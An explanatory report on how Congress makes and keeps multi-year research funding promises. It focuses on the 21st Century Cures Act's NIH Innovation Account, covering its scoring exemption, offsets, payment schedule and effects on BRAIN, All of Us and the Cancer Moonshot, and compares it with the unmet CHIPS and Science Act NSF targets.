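# Multi-year research funding commitments in the United States, from the 21st Century Cures Act to the CHIPS and Science Act

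## How Congress promises and provides research money

Congress decides most federal spending on scientific research one year at a time, but it occasionally promises money five or ten years ahead. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set up a ten-year account of $4.796 billion for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research. Congress provided the full amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), though the yearly instalments fell sharply after 2023. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set rising yearly funding targets for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and education in engineering and the nonmedical sciences, but later Congresses did not meet them. The target for 2026 was $17.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science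 Foundation (NSF)* (2026), but Congress provided about $8.75 billion, based on figures in the Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

### Discretionary and mandatory spending

The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum. Congress sets discretionary spending for each fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Twelve regular appropriations bills cover this spending, which includes defence, food safety and research grants.

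Mandatory spending, which budget laws also call direct spending, comes from a standing law without a yearly appropriation. Medicare and Social Security are funded this way. Such programmes typically rest on permanent law and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Resolution and Spending Legislation*, continue until another law revises or ends them.

Nearly all federal research money is discretionary. NIH had about $47.5 billion for FY2026, and the only mandatory funding the Congressional Research Service lists in that total is $200 million for type 1 diabetes research.

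### The path of a research dollar

An authorization of appropriations is a law that sets up a programme and names a sum Congress may later provide. The programme has no money until Congress passes a second law, the appropriation. Suppose Congress tells NSF to award grants for research on earthquake-resistant concrete and authorizes $100 million a year for five years. If Congress then appropriates $60 million for the first year, NSF cannot draw on the other $40 million, because no law provided it.

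Stronger wording in the first law would not secure the money. Congress may fund an authorized programme at a lower amount or not at all, even where the authorization calls for "not less than" a certain sum, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023). If anything, the named sum works as a ceiling. The phrase "authorized to be appropriated" came into use in the 1920s, and the House and Senate came to read the figure after it as the most that their rules would allow. A member of the House can therefore object that an appropriation of $110 million for the concrete programme exceeds its authorization, but cannot use the same rule to object to $10 million. Either chamber can set the objection aside, however, and Congress has at times funded programmes whose authorizations had expired. An authorization is thus not strictly necessary for funding, nor is it sufficient.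 Congress authorized rising budgets for NSF in laws of 2002, 2007 and 2010, but the Congressional Research Service found that appropriations fell below the authorized levels after each.

The next obstacle is the limit on total spending. Each year the House and Senate appropriations committees divide a total for discretionary spending, normally set by a budget resolution, into allocations for twelve subcommittees. In FY2026 the subcommittee that covers NSF, along with the departments of Commerce and Justice, had $78.0 billion, and the one that covers NIH, along with labour, education and the rest of the health department, had $194.9 billion, according to *Appropriations 101* (2026), a primer from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog group. A dollar for one subcommittee generally means a dollar less for another, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enforceable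 Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process* (2025) notes, and the same trade-off applies within each allocation. The members who wrote the concrete programme into law sit on a different committee from those who must now find $100 million for it, and who must also fund law enforcement from the same allocation.

In some years a spending cap, a limit in law on total discretionary spending, sits above all of this. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 capped FY2024 and FY2025 and backed the caps with automatic cuts. No enforceable cap applies to FY2027, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes. Allocations have weaker backing than caps. A member must raise an objection on the floor, called a point of order, and the chamber can waive it. In the Senate a waiver took 60 votes until that requirement expired at the end of September 2025, after which, the Congressional Research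 Service explains, a simple majority became enough. (The Committee's primer, dated June 2026, still gives 60 votes. The Research Service names the provision that lapsed and the date, so its account looks like the safer one.)

Whether a bill fits under these limits depends on scoring, the official estimate of what the bill costs. A bill that scores too high needs either an exemption or an offset, which is a spending cut or new revenue in the law to pay for its new spending. One exemption is the emergency designation, which frees an appropriation from the caps, in some cases only if the President agrees. For FY2025, Congress designated $234 million for NSF's construction of large research facilities as emergency money. The President did not concur that the need was an emergency, and the Congressional Research Service reports that NSF could not spend the money. The Cures Act instead used a special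 scoring rule that kept its NIH money from counting against the caps.

Even if the concrete programme's $60 million makes it into a bill, Congress still has to pass the bill, and it regularly misses the 1 October deadline. It then either lets funding lapse, which shuts down much of the government, or passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level. FY2027 began under a continuing resolution that held most programmes at FY2026 levels until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (September 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that neither chamber had completed the twelve regular bills by the end of November, and that a senator on the appropriations committee expected only another stopgap lasting into February or March. Funding had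 already lapsed twice that year for at least part of the government.

A continuing resolution keeps funding at last year's level, so a programme that was promised rising sums falls behind its authorized amount. It can shut out a new programme entirely. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary of the FY2027 resolution describes a section that bars agencies from using the money for activities that had no funding and authority in the FY2026 acts. If Congress had authorized the concrete programme in the summer of 2026, NSF could not have spent any of this stopgap money on it.

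Appropriations also differ in how long the money lasts and how tightly Congress ties it to a purpose. Most of NIH's discretionary money is one-year money, which the agency can commit to particular grants or contracts only until the fiscal year ends. Money "available until expended", such as the money in the Cures account, has no such deadline. Congress can also enact an advance appropriation, which becomes available only in a later fiscal year and can take up part of that year's subcommittee allocation. Congress generally appropriates to large accounts and puts its wishes for particular programmes in accompanying reports, which agencies usually follow but which do not bind them. For example, NSF could receive its full research appropriation while the $60 million for concrete appeared only in a report.

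After Congress enacts an appropriation, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must apportion the money, often by quarter, which controls how fast an agency may spend it. Apportionment applies to money Congress has already provided, unlike the President's budget, which is sent to Congress earlier in the cycle and which the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) describes as a set of recommendations. Withholding or delaying appropriated money is called impoundment. Under a 1974 law, the President may defer spending temporarily or ask Congress for a rescission, a law that cancels money already appropriated but not yet committed. A review in Lawfare of apportionments from January 2025 to January 2026 examined OMB's use of a label called Category C, which sets money aside for a later fiscal year. It treated some of those uses as delays and others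 as cuts made without Congress. Multi-year money is more exposed to this tactic because OMB can only set money aside for a later year if it will still be available then.

The agency then awards grants. An award is an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay, and the payments that follow are outlays. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025) notes that outlays may come in later fiscal years than the obligations they settle, so a university can draw on a grant well after the year Congress appropriated the money. Awards and payments can still be disrupted. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the spending of that year's research money as "in flux" because of reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts at the agencies.

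### Promises that fail by inaction and promises that fail by action

Congress cannot close these gaps by forbidding its successors to underfund the programme. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, quote the principle that one legislature "may not bind the legislative authority of its successors" and report that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom. For example, the act that set up the Department of Energy made appropriations under it subject to annual authorization, but if Congress skips the authorization and appropriates anyway, the appropriation is valid. Saturno calls such clauses directives from Congress to itself, which it is free to follow or alter. Where two statutes truly conflict, the later one governs.

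A later Congress can break any promise of future research money, but the steps it must take to do so vary greatly from one promise to another.

As authorized, the concrete programme fails if a later Congress does nothing. Nobody has to oppose earthquake research for this to happen. A tight allocation or a deadlock that ends in a stopgap is enough, and there may be no recorded vote showing who decided against the money. If the law itself provided $100 million on each 1 October for five years, instead of only authorizing that amount each year, the programme would be mandatory spending, and the money would arrive even if the next Congress did nothing. To stop it, opponents would have to pass a new law, which takes majorities in both chambers and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An advance appropriation gives the same protection over a shorter period.

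Economists have modelled this difference. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) defines mandatory spending as an allocation that stays in force until the parties change it, and discretionary spending as one that disappears unless they reach a new agreement. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget each period between a public good and transfers to themselves. Spending on the public good was higher when it was mandatory. This theoretical result comes from a simplified model and does not show how much more a real research agency would get, but it supports the idea that the default matters even when every rule can be rewritten.

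Research promises that fail only if someone acts to stop them are much sturdier, but Congress does not make all its promises that way, mostly, it seems, because they use up budget room at enactment. New mandatory spending counts against the allocation of the committee that writes it, both for the first year and for the whole period of the budget resolution. For the second version of the concrete programme, the committee therefore has to find room for $500 million at the start. The first version needs no such room because it provides no money, but it leaves later appropriators, who may have had no part in the promise, with the hard choice of whether to fund it.

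Mandatory money can have an end date. Congress has to act to stop the money before that date, but afterwards, like discretionary money, it lapses unless Congress renews it. The current extension of NIH's type 1 diabetes money, for example, runs out on 31 December 2026. A President can also delay either kind of money by impounding it, without a new law from Congress, although the courts may later rule on the delay.

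The Cures account fits this test less well. Congress had to appropriate each instalment separately, so the promise could have failed through inaction in any of ten years, as the NSF targets did, but it never failed. The likely reason is the special scoring rule, which let appropriators pay each instalment without taking the money from anything else under the caps.

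## How the Cures Act's NIH Innovation Account worked

The Cures account began as a plan for mandatory spending. In July 2015 the House took up H.R. 6, the first version of the Cures Act, which would have given a new "NIH and Cures Innovation Fund" $1.86 billion a year from FY2016 to FY2020. NIH's share was $1.75 billion a year, or $8.75 billion in all. Most of the other $110 million a year was for new work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *21st Century Cures Act* (2015), the yearly sum is "authorized to be appropriated, and appropriated". The words "and appropriated" made the fund mandatory, because an authorization alone provides no money.

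In May 2015 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an earlier draft of the Act with $10 billion for NIH. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, treated this new money as discretionary. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *$12 Billion Cures Bill Advances in House* attributed this to an apparent drafting error. The draft included about $12 billion in savings, which a discretionary fund would not have needed.

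H.R. 6 set conditions on how NIH could spend the fund's money. Each year, NIH had to put at least $500 million into projects that its institutes matched dollar for dollar from other funds. At least 35 percent of the remainder had to go to early-career researchers and at least 20 percent to high-risk research. The money had to add to the health department's other funding, not replace it. Any limits that the latest appropriations act placed on NIH programmes would have applied to the fund too, so appropriators would have kept some control over money they had not provided.

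### The Brat amendment and the 2016 compromise

Representative Dave Brat of Virginia offered an amendment that kept the fund's $1.86 billion and five-year term but removed the words that appropriated the money. It also removed the requirement that the fund's money add to existing budgets.

Brat supported the rest of the bill but objected to mandatory programmes in general. He told the House that they would absorb all federal revenue by 2027, and that Congress could easily find $2 billion for medical research in a $3.5 trillion budget if it ranked its priorities. Tom McClintock of California said the bill avoided budget discipline. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania wanted to force members to make the hard choices themselves. Darrell Issa of California objected to the financing because the fund would spend for five years, while the savings would take ten years to arrive and would depend heavily on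 selling oil from the national reserve.

Fred Upton of Michigan, who chaired the committee behind the bill, answered that CBO had found that the spending was fully paid for and that the bill would reduce the deficit by more than $500 million in the first decade. Susan Brooks of Indiana pointed out that the fund ended after five years. Frank Pallone of New Jersey said that, after inflation, NIH had $8.2 billion less to spend in FY2015 than in FY2003, and that the bill would be ineffective without a guaranteed stream of money. Gene Green of Texas told members who liked the current state of research funding to vote with Brat.

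Brat's worry about long-run debt applied poorly to a fund with an end date and its own offsets, and the claim that $2 billion would be easy to find was even weaker. The appropriators who fund NIH divide one subcommittee's allocation, not the full $3.5 trillion. Under the amendment, NIH's $1.75 billion would have had to come out of that allocation each year, at the expense of schools, job training or the rest of the health department. Issa had a better point. Budget rules accept savings spread over ten years, but once NIH has spent the money, a later Congress can still undo the savings scheduled for years six to ten.

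The House rejected the amendment 281 to 141 and passed the bill the same day, 344 to 77. At least 50 members who wanted the money to be discretionary must therefore have voted for the bill.

The Senate's health committee approved a package of 19 bills in early 2016, and that autumn Congress combined material from both chambers in a new text. The House passed it by 392 to 26 and the Senate by 94 to 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)*, and President Obama signed it on 13 December. NIH's funding had shrunk to $4.796 billion over ten years, averaging about $480 million a year, a little over a quarter of the annual amount in H.R. 6. Congress would also have to release it one year at a time.

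Brat's side won yearly control of the funding in 2016, after losing it in 2015. Upton's side kept the other advantage of mandatory money: NIH's new funds would not compete with other programmes for room in the budget. *KEY VOTE*, a call by the conservative advocacy group Heritage Action for members to vote no, objected that the new spending was not subject to the caps. The Obama administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2016) praised a bill that "dedicates more than $6 billion" to health priorities, but "dedicates" overstated the commitment, since no agency could spend the money until Congress voted again.

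### Section 1001, step by step

Section 1001 of the *21st Century Cures Act* (2016) created the NIH Innovation Account in the Treasury and scheduled ten yearly transfers into it from the government's general fund. The transfers needed no further vote by Congress, and in this respect the design resembles mandatory spending.

Money in the account stayed "unavailable" until Congress appropriated it. For each year from FY2017 to FY2026, the Act authorized an appropriation from the account to NIH's director, up to the amount transferred into it. Once appropriated, the money had no expiry date.

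Unusually, when Congress appropriated money from the account, scorekeepers had to subtract the same amount from their official estimate of the bill's cost. They subtracted both the budget authority, which is the legal power to commit money, and the resulting outlays. This rule applied to estimates under the 1974 law governing subcommittee allocations and the 1985 law governing the spending caps. The account's balance fell by the same amount, so appropriators could use each dollar of the exemption only once.

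The Act does not make clear whether Congress could skip an instalment and release the money later without counting it against the discretionary spending limits. It limits the subtraction to the total amount "remaining in the Account". If Congress had skipped the $496 million due in FY2018, the money would have stayed there, and on a plain reading appropriators could have released it later under the same exemption. However, the ceilings for individual projects are set year by year, and the Congressional Research Service's *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act’s Discretionary Spending Limits* (2019) describes the exemption as covering only the amount authorized for each year. Congress never skipped an instalment, so nobody had to settle the question.

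Those ceilings covered four projects:

- up to $1,800 million for cancer research, ending in FY2023
- up to $1,511 million for the BRAIN Initiative, which develops new tools for studying the brain
- up to $1,455 million for the Precision Medicine Initiative, including a large group of research volunteers
- up to $30 million for research with adult stem cells, ending in FY2020, with grant recipients matching each federal dollar from non-federal sources

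The four amounts add up to exactly $4,796 million, and each year's ceilings add up to that year's transfer. In FY2023, the ceilings were $450 million for BRAIN, $419 million for precision medicine and $216 million for cancer, for a total of $1,085 million. The schedule therefore left no room for NIH to move, say, $50 million of that year's BRAIN money to another heading.

Agencies often have some power to move money between accounts, but section 1001 of the Act overrode any such power, so NIH could spend these funds only on the four projects. NIH's director also had to send Congress a work plan within 180 days and a spending report each year. Both went to the committees that had written the programme and to the appropriations committees, which could then see how NIH had used the last instalment before releasing the next.

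The whole section expired on 30 September 2026, ending the transfers and the subtraction. The final yearly report was due the next day. Congress can still fund the same research, but only from ordinary appropriations. For FY2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion of base funding, in line with the subcommittee's allocation. The only additional discretionary money it lists is for policing benefit payments and for emergency help with heating bills.

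### What the subtraction did to an appropriator's choices

Suppose the subcommittee responsible for NIH has an illustrative allocation of $200 billion for FY2023 and is deciding whether to provide $1,085 million for research. The table compares an ordinary research programme with the Cures account, in millions of dollars, if the subcommittee uses its full allocation.

| Choice | Research money | Everything else | Total provided | Charged to the allocation |
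|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programme, funded | 1,085 | 198,915 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Ordinary programme, refused | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cures account, funded | 1,085 | 200,000 | 201,085 | 200,000 |
| Cures account, refused | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under the ordinary programme, every other group that depends on the subcommittee has a reason to want the research money cut, because refusing it frees $1,085 million for schools or job training. Refusing the Cures money frees nothing for them, so an appropriator who cares only about schools has no reason to oppose it and may well trade a vote for it.

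The exemption covered only the balance in the account. If the subcommittee had appropriated $1,200 million under the same heading in FY2023, with no money left over from earlier years, the $115 million above the balance would have counted like any other spending.

Refusing to release the account's funds would still have saved the government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act’s Discretionary Spending Limits* (2025) notes that exempt spending still counts toward total federal spending and the deficit, so a Congress set on borrowing less had a motive to leave the funds in the account. The device worked on members who wanted to spend the money on something else, who are probably more common on an appropriations committee.

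Appropriators could also use the account to free money for other programmes. If they had planned to give BRAIN $600 million of base funding in FY2023, for example, they could have released the account's $450 million for BRAIN, cut its base funding to $150 million, and spent the difference elsewhere. BRAIN would still have received $600 million, but the money meant for research would in effect have paid for another programme. Section 1001 has no clause against this kind of substitution, although H.R. 6 did. Such a clause could not have bound later appropriators, but BRAIN's defenders could have cited it.

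### Years with and without spending caps

Most accounts of the Cures Act describe the subtraction as a way around the caps, and in capped years it clearly was one. Statutory caps covered FY2012 to FY2021 and returned for FY2024 and FY2025. CBO's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2017* (2017) puts both the adjusted nondefence cap and the appropriations subject to it at $553,553 million, so Congress had no room left. The report lists the $872 million for the Cures Act's three accounts (NIH, FDA and opioid grants) separately, below the total. If that money had counted, Congress would have had to cut $872 million elsewhere or face automatic cuts across nondefence programmes.

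The same thing happened in FY2024, when base nondefence spending again equalled the cap, at $703.65 billion, and another $457 million of Cures money was not counted toward it. Congress did not have to renew the exemption when it wrote the new caps in 2023, because they operated through the 1985 law and the Cures Act already required scorekeepers to leave the money out of any estimate under that law.

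The subtraction works differently from the better-known exemption for emergencies. Emergency spending counts toward the cap, which rises to make room for it if the President agrees to the designation. Cures money was not counted and did not need the President's agreement, which NSF's construction money for FY2025 failed to get. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service called the Cures exemption unique. Congress copied it the next year for harbour maintenance, and that exemption has since become the larger of the two, with $2.83 billion outside the caps in FY2024.

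No statutory cap applied in FY2022, FY2023 or FY2026. Those three years account for $1,807 million, or 38 percent, of NIH's Cures Act money, including the largest instalment. If the subtraction had applied only when spending was measured against caps, appropriators would have had to fit these sums into their ordinary allocations.

They did not have to, because the subtraction also covered estimates under the 1974 Act. CBO (2022) left $1,135 million out of its estimate of the FY2023 appropriations and cited both the 1974 and the 1985 laws as the reason. The figure matches the scheduled $1,085 million for NIH plus $50 million for FDA. In its estimate for FY2026, CBO (2026) left out the final $226 million, along with $305 million of outlays. (Outlays can exceed the year's new money because NIH was still paying out grants from earlier instalments.)

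The benefit was probably smaller in the years without spending caps, because subcommittee allocations are enforced less strictly than caps. But appropriators work under allocations every year, and a subcommittee could still release the Cures money without exceeding its allocation or cutting anything else.

### Where the savings came from

Congress paired the three accounts with offsets elsewhere in the Act, without which their exemption from the limits would have been harder to defend. CBO's *Direct Spending And Revenue Effects For H.R. 34* (2016) lists the offsets, and the table gives their ten-year savings in millions of dollars. The first column shows how much spending authority Congress cancelled, and the second shows how much CBO expected payments to fall as a result.

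| Source | Budget authority | Outlays |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | 3,500 | 3,461 |
| Sales from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Medicare payments for infusion drugs | 660 | 660 |
| Affordable Care Act money for US territories | 464 | 0 |
| Medicare coverage of home infusion therapy | 372 | 372 |
| Medicaid payments for medical equipment | 370 | 370 |
| Smaller items, on balance a cost | −133 | −133 |
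| Total | 6,273 | 5,770 |

CBO counted $6,306 million towards the accounts, including about $32 million of new revenue from civil penalties, compared with transfers of $6,296 million. The savings exceeded the transfers to the three accounts by exactly $1 million in each of the ten years.

NIH's payments were clearly matched to the savings that offset them, which may explain why the amounts were so uneven. The cut to the Prevention and Public Health Fund rose from $500 million in FY2022 to $1 billion in FY2023, fell to $300 million in FY2024 and then ended. NIH's payments rose and fell in the same years. The schedule seems to reflect when savings were available, and it is hard to see how a plan for brain or cancer research would have produced it.

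Heritage Action called the offsets budget gimmicks and singled out the Prevention Fund. CBO's figures only partly support that charge. It fits the $464 million for the territories, because CBO expected that canceling the money would not reduce actual payments, presumably because the territories were never going to use it. Selling oil raises cash once and leaves a smaller reserve. But CBO expected nearly all of the Prevention Fund cut to lower payments within the decade. Trust for America's Health, a public health group that welcomed the Act's opioid money, warned in *Deeply Disappointed Congress Utilized the Prevention Fund* (2016) that the cut would limit the country's ability to prevent disease.

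The savings, measured in outlays, fell about $500 million short of the $6.3 billion in the accounts. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget made the same comparison in *Cures Bill Has Been Released* but was not very concerned, because agencies would probably not spend all of the money within ten years and might never spend some of it.

### How section 1004 guarded the account

Section 1004 dealt with two ways in which Congress might have used the same savings twice.

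One way the savings could have been spent twice was through the pay-as-you-go scorecards. Under a 2010 law, the White House budget office tracks how new laws change mandatory spending and revenue, and a net cost at the end of a session triggers automatic cuts. The Senate had a similar rule. The Cures Act's offsets were cuts in mandatory spending, but the research money they paid for was discretionary and did not belong on these scorecards. Without an exemption, the scorecards would have shown a credit of several billion dollars. A later Congress could have used that credit to pay for a new farm programme, for example, and the Prevention Fund cut would then have covered both the farm programme and NIH. Section 1004 prevented this by keeping the effects of the Act's whole first division, which held both the accounts and the offsets, off the scorecards.

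The other route was to take money from the account itself. Cancelling money in a mandatory fund normally scores as a saving, which makes it an attractive way for Congress to offset new spending. Under section 1004, however, a law that "rescinds or reduces" amounts in the Cures accounts does not score as a reduction in direct spending. In October 2022, for example, the account was due to hold $1,085 million that Congress had not yet released. If a committee had cancelled the whole balance to spend the same amount on road repairs, it would still have had to find $1,085 million of offsets.

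The Prevention Fund shows what can happen without such a rule. The Affordable Care Act had set it up with mandatory money, so its payments, unlike NIH's, did not depend on a yearly vote. That made it the safer commitment if Congress did nothing. But in the Cures Act, Congress took $3.5 billion from the fund as an offset, while giving the act's own accounts a protection that the fund had lacked.

Section 1004 offered limited protection because it removed a reward for cancelling the money but did not forbid cancelling it. A later Congress could have repealed the section in the same bill that cancelled the money. The section also did nothing to deter members who just wanted the government to spend less.

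### The accounts for the FDA and for opioid grants

The Cures Act set up two more accounts with the same rules. Congress had to appropriate the money before it could be spent, the appropriated amounts were subtracted from the cost estimates used to enforce budget limits, and the money could not be used for other purposes.

The FDA Innovation Account held $500 million for FY2017 to FY2025, in yearly amounts of $20 million to $75 million, to help the agency carry out new duties under the Act. Congress gave the FDA more freedom than NIH, because the law lists the FDA's permitted activities but sets no ceiling for each. The official totals for money outside the limits in FY2017, FY2023 and FY2024 match the scheduled amounts, which indicates that the FDA received its full share in those years. For FY2025, the White House budget office expected $182 million across the NIH and FDA accounts, which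 was also the scheduled amount. The FDA's section expired on 30 September 2025, a year before NIH's.

The opioid account was larger but lasted only two years. It provided $500 million in FY2017, which was already under way when the Act passed, and another $500 million in FY2018. The money was for grants to states, with preference for those where opioid addiction was most common. NIH's schedule had eight more yearly instalments after FY2018. CBO's FY2017 figures include the first $500 million of opioid money in full. The exemption continued to apply while states were drawing on the grants. CBO (2018) still excluded $260 million of outlays at the agency that ran the programme from its FY2019 estimate, although the account had no new money that year.

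## The Cures Act's payment schedule and the programmes that depended on it

Congress released all ten instalments of the NIH Innovation Account, each in the year it fell due and in the full amount. The Congressional Research Service breaks the payments down by project, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Cancer Moonshot | BRAIN | Precision medicine | Adult stem cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
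| 2017 | 300 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 352 |
| 2018 | 300 | 86 | 100 | 10 | 496 |
| 2019 | 400 | 115 | 186 | 10 | 711 |
| 2020 | 195 | 140 | 149 | 8 | 492 |
| 2021 | 195 | 100 | 109 | – | 404 |
| 2022 | 194 | 152 | 150 | – | 496 |
| 2023 | 216 | 450 | 419 | – | 1,085 |
| 2024 | – | 172 | 235 | – | 407 |
| 2025 | – | 91 | 36 | – | 127 |
| 2026 | – | 195 | 31 | – | 226 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,511 | 1,455 | 30 | 4,796 |

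(The Congressional Research Service's June 2024 edition of the same report prints the grand total as $4,766 million. That looks like a misprint, since its own columns add up to $4,796 million.)

For FY2026, President Trump asked Congress to cut NIH's total funding by 40.6 percent, to $27.9 billion, and to merge 19 of its institutes and centres into eight, but his request included the Cures Act account's $226 million in full. The White House may have kept that money because dropping it would not have let the subcommittee spend more on other programmes under its allocation. Congress rejected the cut and the mergers, and appropriated the $226 million.

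### Why the payments rose and fell

The yearly totals were probably set to match the offsetting savings. The evidence is circumstantial, but in CBO's estimate the savings almost exactly equalled the transfers in all ten years.

The offsets explain how much money was available each year, but not how Congress divided it. Opioid grants received $500 million in each of the first two years and nothing after that, which helps to explain why NIH's instalment rose to $711 million in FY2019. Within NIH's share, the Cancer Moonshot, a programme to speed up cancer research, received $1,000 million of its $1,800 million in the first three years. BRAIN and precision medicine together received $537 million in those years and $869 million in FY2023 alone.

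Cures money for BRAIN therefore nearly tripled in one year and fell by 62 percent in the next. Because Cures money does not expire, NIH could have softened the swing by holding back part of the FY2023 instalment for leaner years. Yearly budgets record what Congress provided, so they may overstate how sharply the research itself grew and shrank.

### The schedule as a ceiling

Congress never appropriated more than the scheduled amount. It came closest in FY2025, when it funded NIH for the whole year through a continuing resolution instead of a regular appropriations bill. The resolution repeated FY2024 levels for nearly everything but made an exception for the Innovation Account, which would otherwise have received $407 million again.

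Congress made an exception for the Cures Act account in section 1905 of the resolution, which set it at $127 million, the amount the Act had scheduled for FY2025. Precision medicine lost $199 million compared with the year before, and BRAIN lost $81 million. Every other NIH account kept its FY2024 funding, so this provision caused essentially all of the $276 million fall in NIH's total that year.

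A continuing resolution usually hurts a programme whose promised money is rising. Because the money promised to these two projects was falling, a plain extension would have given them an extra $280 million. Congress probably prevented this because the scoring rule exempted only money that was in the account. The account received $127 million for FY2025 and had nothing left over from earlier years, so another $280 million would have been ordinary spending and counted against that year's cap.

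### The BRAIN Initiative

BRAIN began in 2013, before the Cures Act, and has drawn on both base funding and Cures money since FY2017. The table shows the two amounts separately from FY2022 onwards, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Cures money | Base funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 (probable) | 620 |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
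| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative's funding figures from FY2023 onwards are consistent. *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, published by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives a peak of $680 million and describes a cut of about 40 percent in FY2024 with base funding unchanged. Subtracting the $450 million of Cures money from the peak leaves a base of $230 million, which matches the figure in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) put the FY2026 total at $429 million, $108 million more than the year before, which makes the FY2025 total $321 million.

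BRAIN's base funding for FY2022 is less certain. The Transmitter reports that BRAIN received $468 million from NIH that year. Because the article treats the Cures Act as a separate stream, the $468 million is probably base funding alone, and it is listed that way in the table. If it was the whole budget, the base was $316 million.

On either reading, BRAIN's base funding fell in FY2023, while its Cures money rose by $298 million, nearly tripling. Base funding fell by $238 million on the more likely reading and by $86 million on the other. Nothing in the final Act prevented Cures money from replacing base funding. On the more likely reading, about 80 cents of each new Cures dollar did so, and the programme grew by only $60 million.

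This switch did little harm in FY2023, when BRAIN had more money than ever. But the base stayed at $230 million as the Cures money shrank, so by FY2025 BRAIN's budget had fallen to less than half its peak. With a base of $468 million, BRAIN would have had $559 million that year, even with the smaller Cures instalment.

The schedule had been public law since 2016. Alice Luo Clayton, a former senior science adviser to the BRAIN Initiative, told The Transmitter that the end of the money was no surprise, but that it came in a volatile period for research funding. The budget figures show how much money BRAIN lost, but that volatility makes the resulting damage harder to trace. NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Transmitter, but the drop cannot be attributed to the Cures schedule alone. NIH had also begun paying for more multi-year grants up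 front, which contributed to the drop, and laboratories faced cancelled grants and slow payments that year.

The schedule then helped BRAIN in FY2026. Its Cures money rose from $91 million to $195 million, an increase that Congress had set ten years earlier and that didn't have to be negotiated that year. Base funding rose by $4 million. BRAIN's total budget grew by a third, while NIH's grew by 1 percent.

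### The All of Us cohort

All of Us, the large, long-term study at the centre of the Precision Medicine Initiative, collects health records, DNA and survey answers from volunteers across the United States. It relied on Cures Act money even more heavily than BRAIN did.

The All of Us study's budget was $541 million in FY2023 and had fallen by 72 percent by FY2026, according to *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026). The Friends of All of Us Research Program, a coalition that includes some of the study's enrolment partners, sent this letter to appropriators. The reduction leaves about $150 million in FY2026. If all of the Cures Act's precision medicine instalments went to the study, they supplied $419 million of its budget in FY2023, or 77 percent, and $31 million in FY2026.

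The rest of the study's money, its base funding, therefore came to about $120 million in both years and replaced almost none of the $388 million drop in Cures funding. If base funding also held steady in the years between, All of Us had roughly $355 million in FY2024 and $155 million in FY2025, so the whole decline took two years.

Cohort studies are poorly suited to this kind of funding because much of their value comes from following the same people over time, and they have to keep samples and data secure whether or not they are enrolling anyone. All of Us had nearly 900,000 participants by June 2026 and had sequenced the whole genomes of 535,000 of them. For FY2027 the administration proposed giving the study $113.8 million from the NIH director's budget, slightly less than its approximate base funding in FY2026, with no additional Cures Act money.

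The coalition warned that this would cover little beyond data security and the upkeep of existing data and samples, putting at risk new enrolment and follow-up tests and reports for people already in the study. The groups making these predictions want the money, and their letter does not give the cost of each activity. But a study that has lost almost three-quarters of its budget in three years would have to cut something substantial, and it is easier to stop enrolling people than to stop storing their data and samples.

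### The Cancer Moonshot

The Moonshot's Cures money ended before that of the other two projects, with a final $216 million in FY2023. Its later funding is harder to trace because Congress mostly appropriates money to institutes, which divide it among projects. The best available measure is the budget of the National Cancer Institute, which received the Moonshot's Cures money.

The Congressional Research Service found that the institute's funding, including Cures transfers, fell by $93 million in FY2024. The lost Cures instalment was $216 million, so the institute's ordinary appropriation must have risen by about $123 million, covering 57 percent of the loss. Funding was flat in FY2025 and rose by $131 million in FY2026, to $7,352 million. That was about $38 million more than the institute's FY2023 total, including Cures money, before adjusting for inflation.

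The Biden administration had wanted a much larger replacement, and in its FY2025 request it proposed $1,448 million of new mandatory funding for the Moonshot. This money would not have counted against the subcommittee's allocation. Congress did not provide it, and the only mandatory funding in NIH's final FY2025 total was for type 1 diabetes research.

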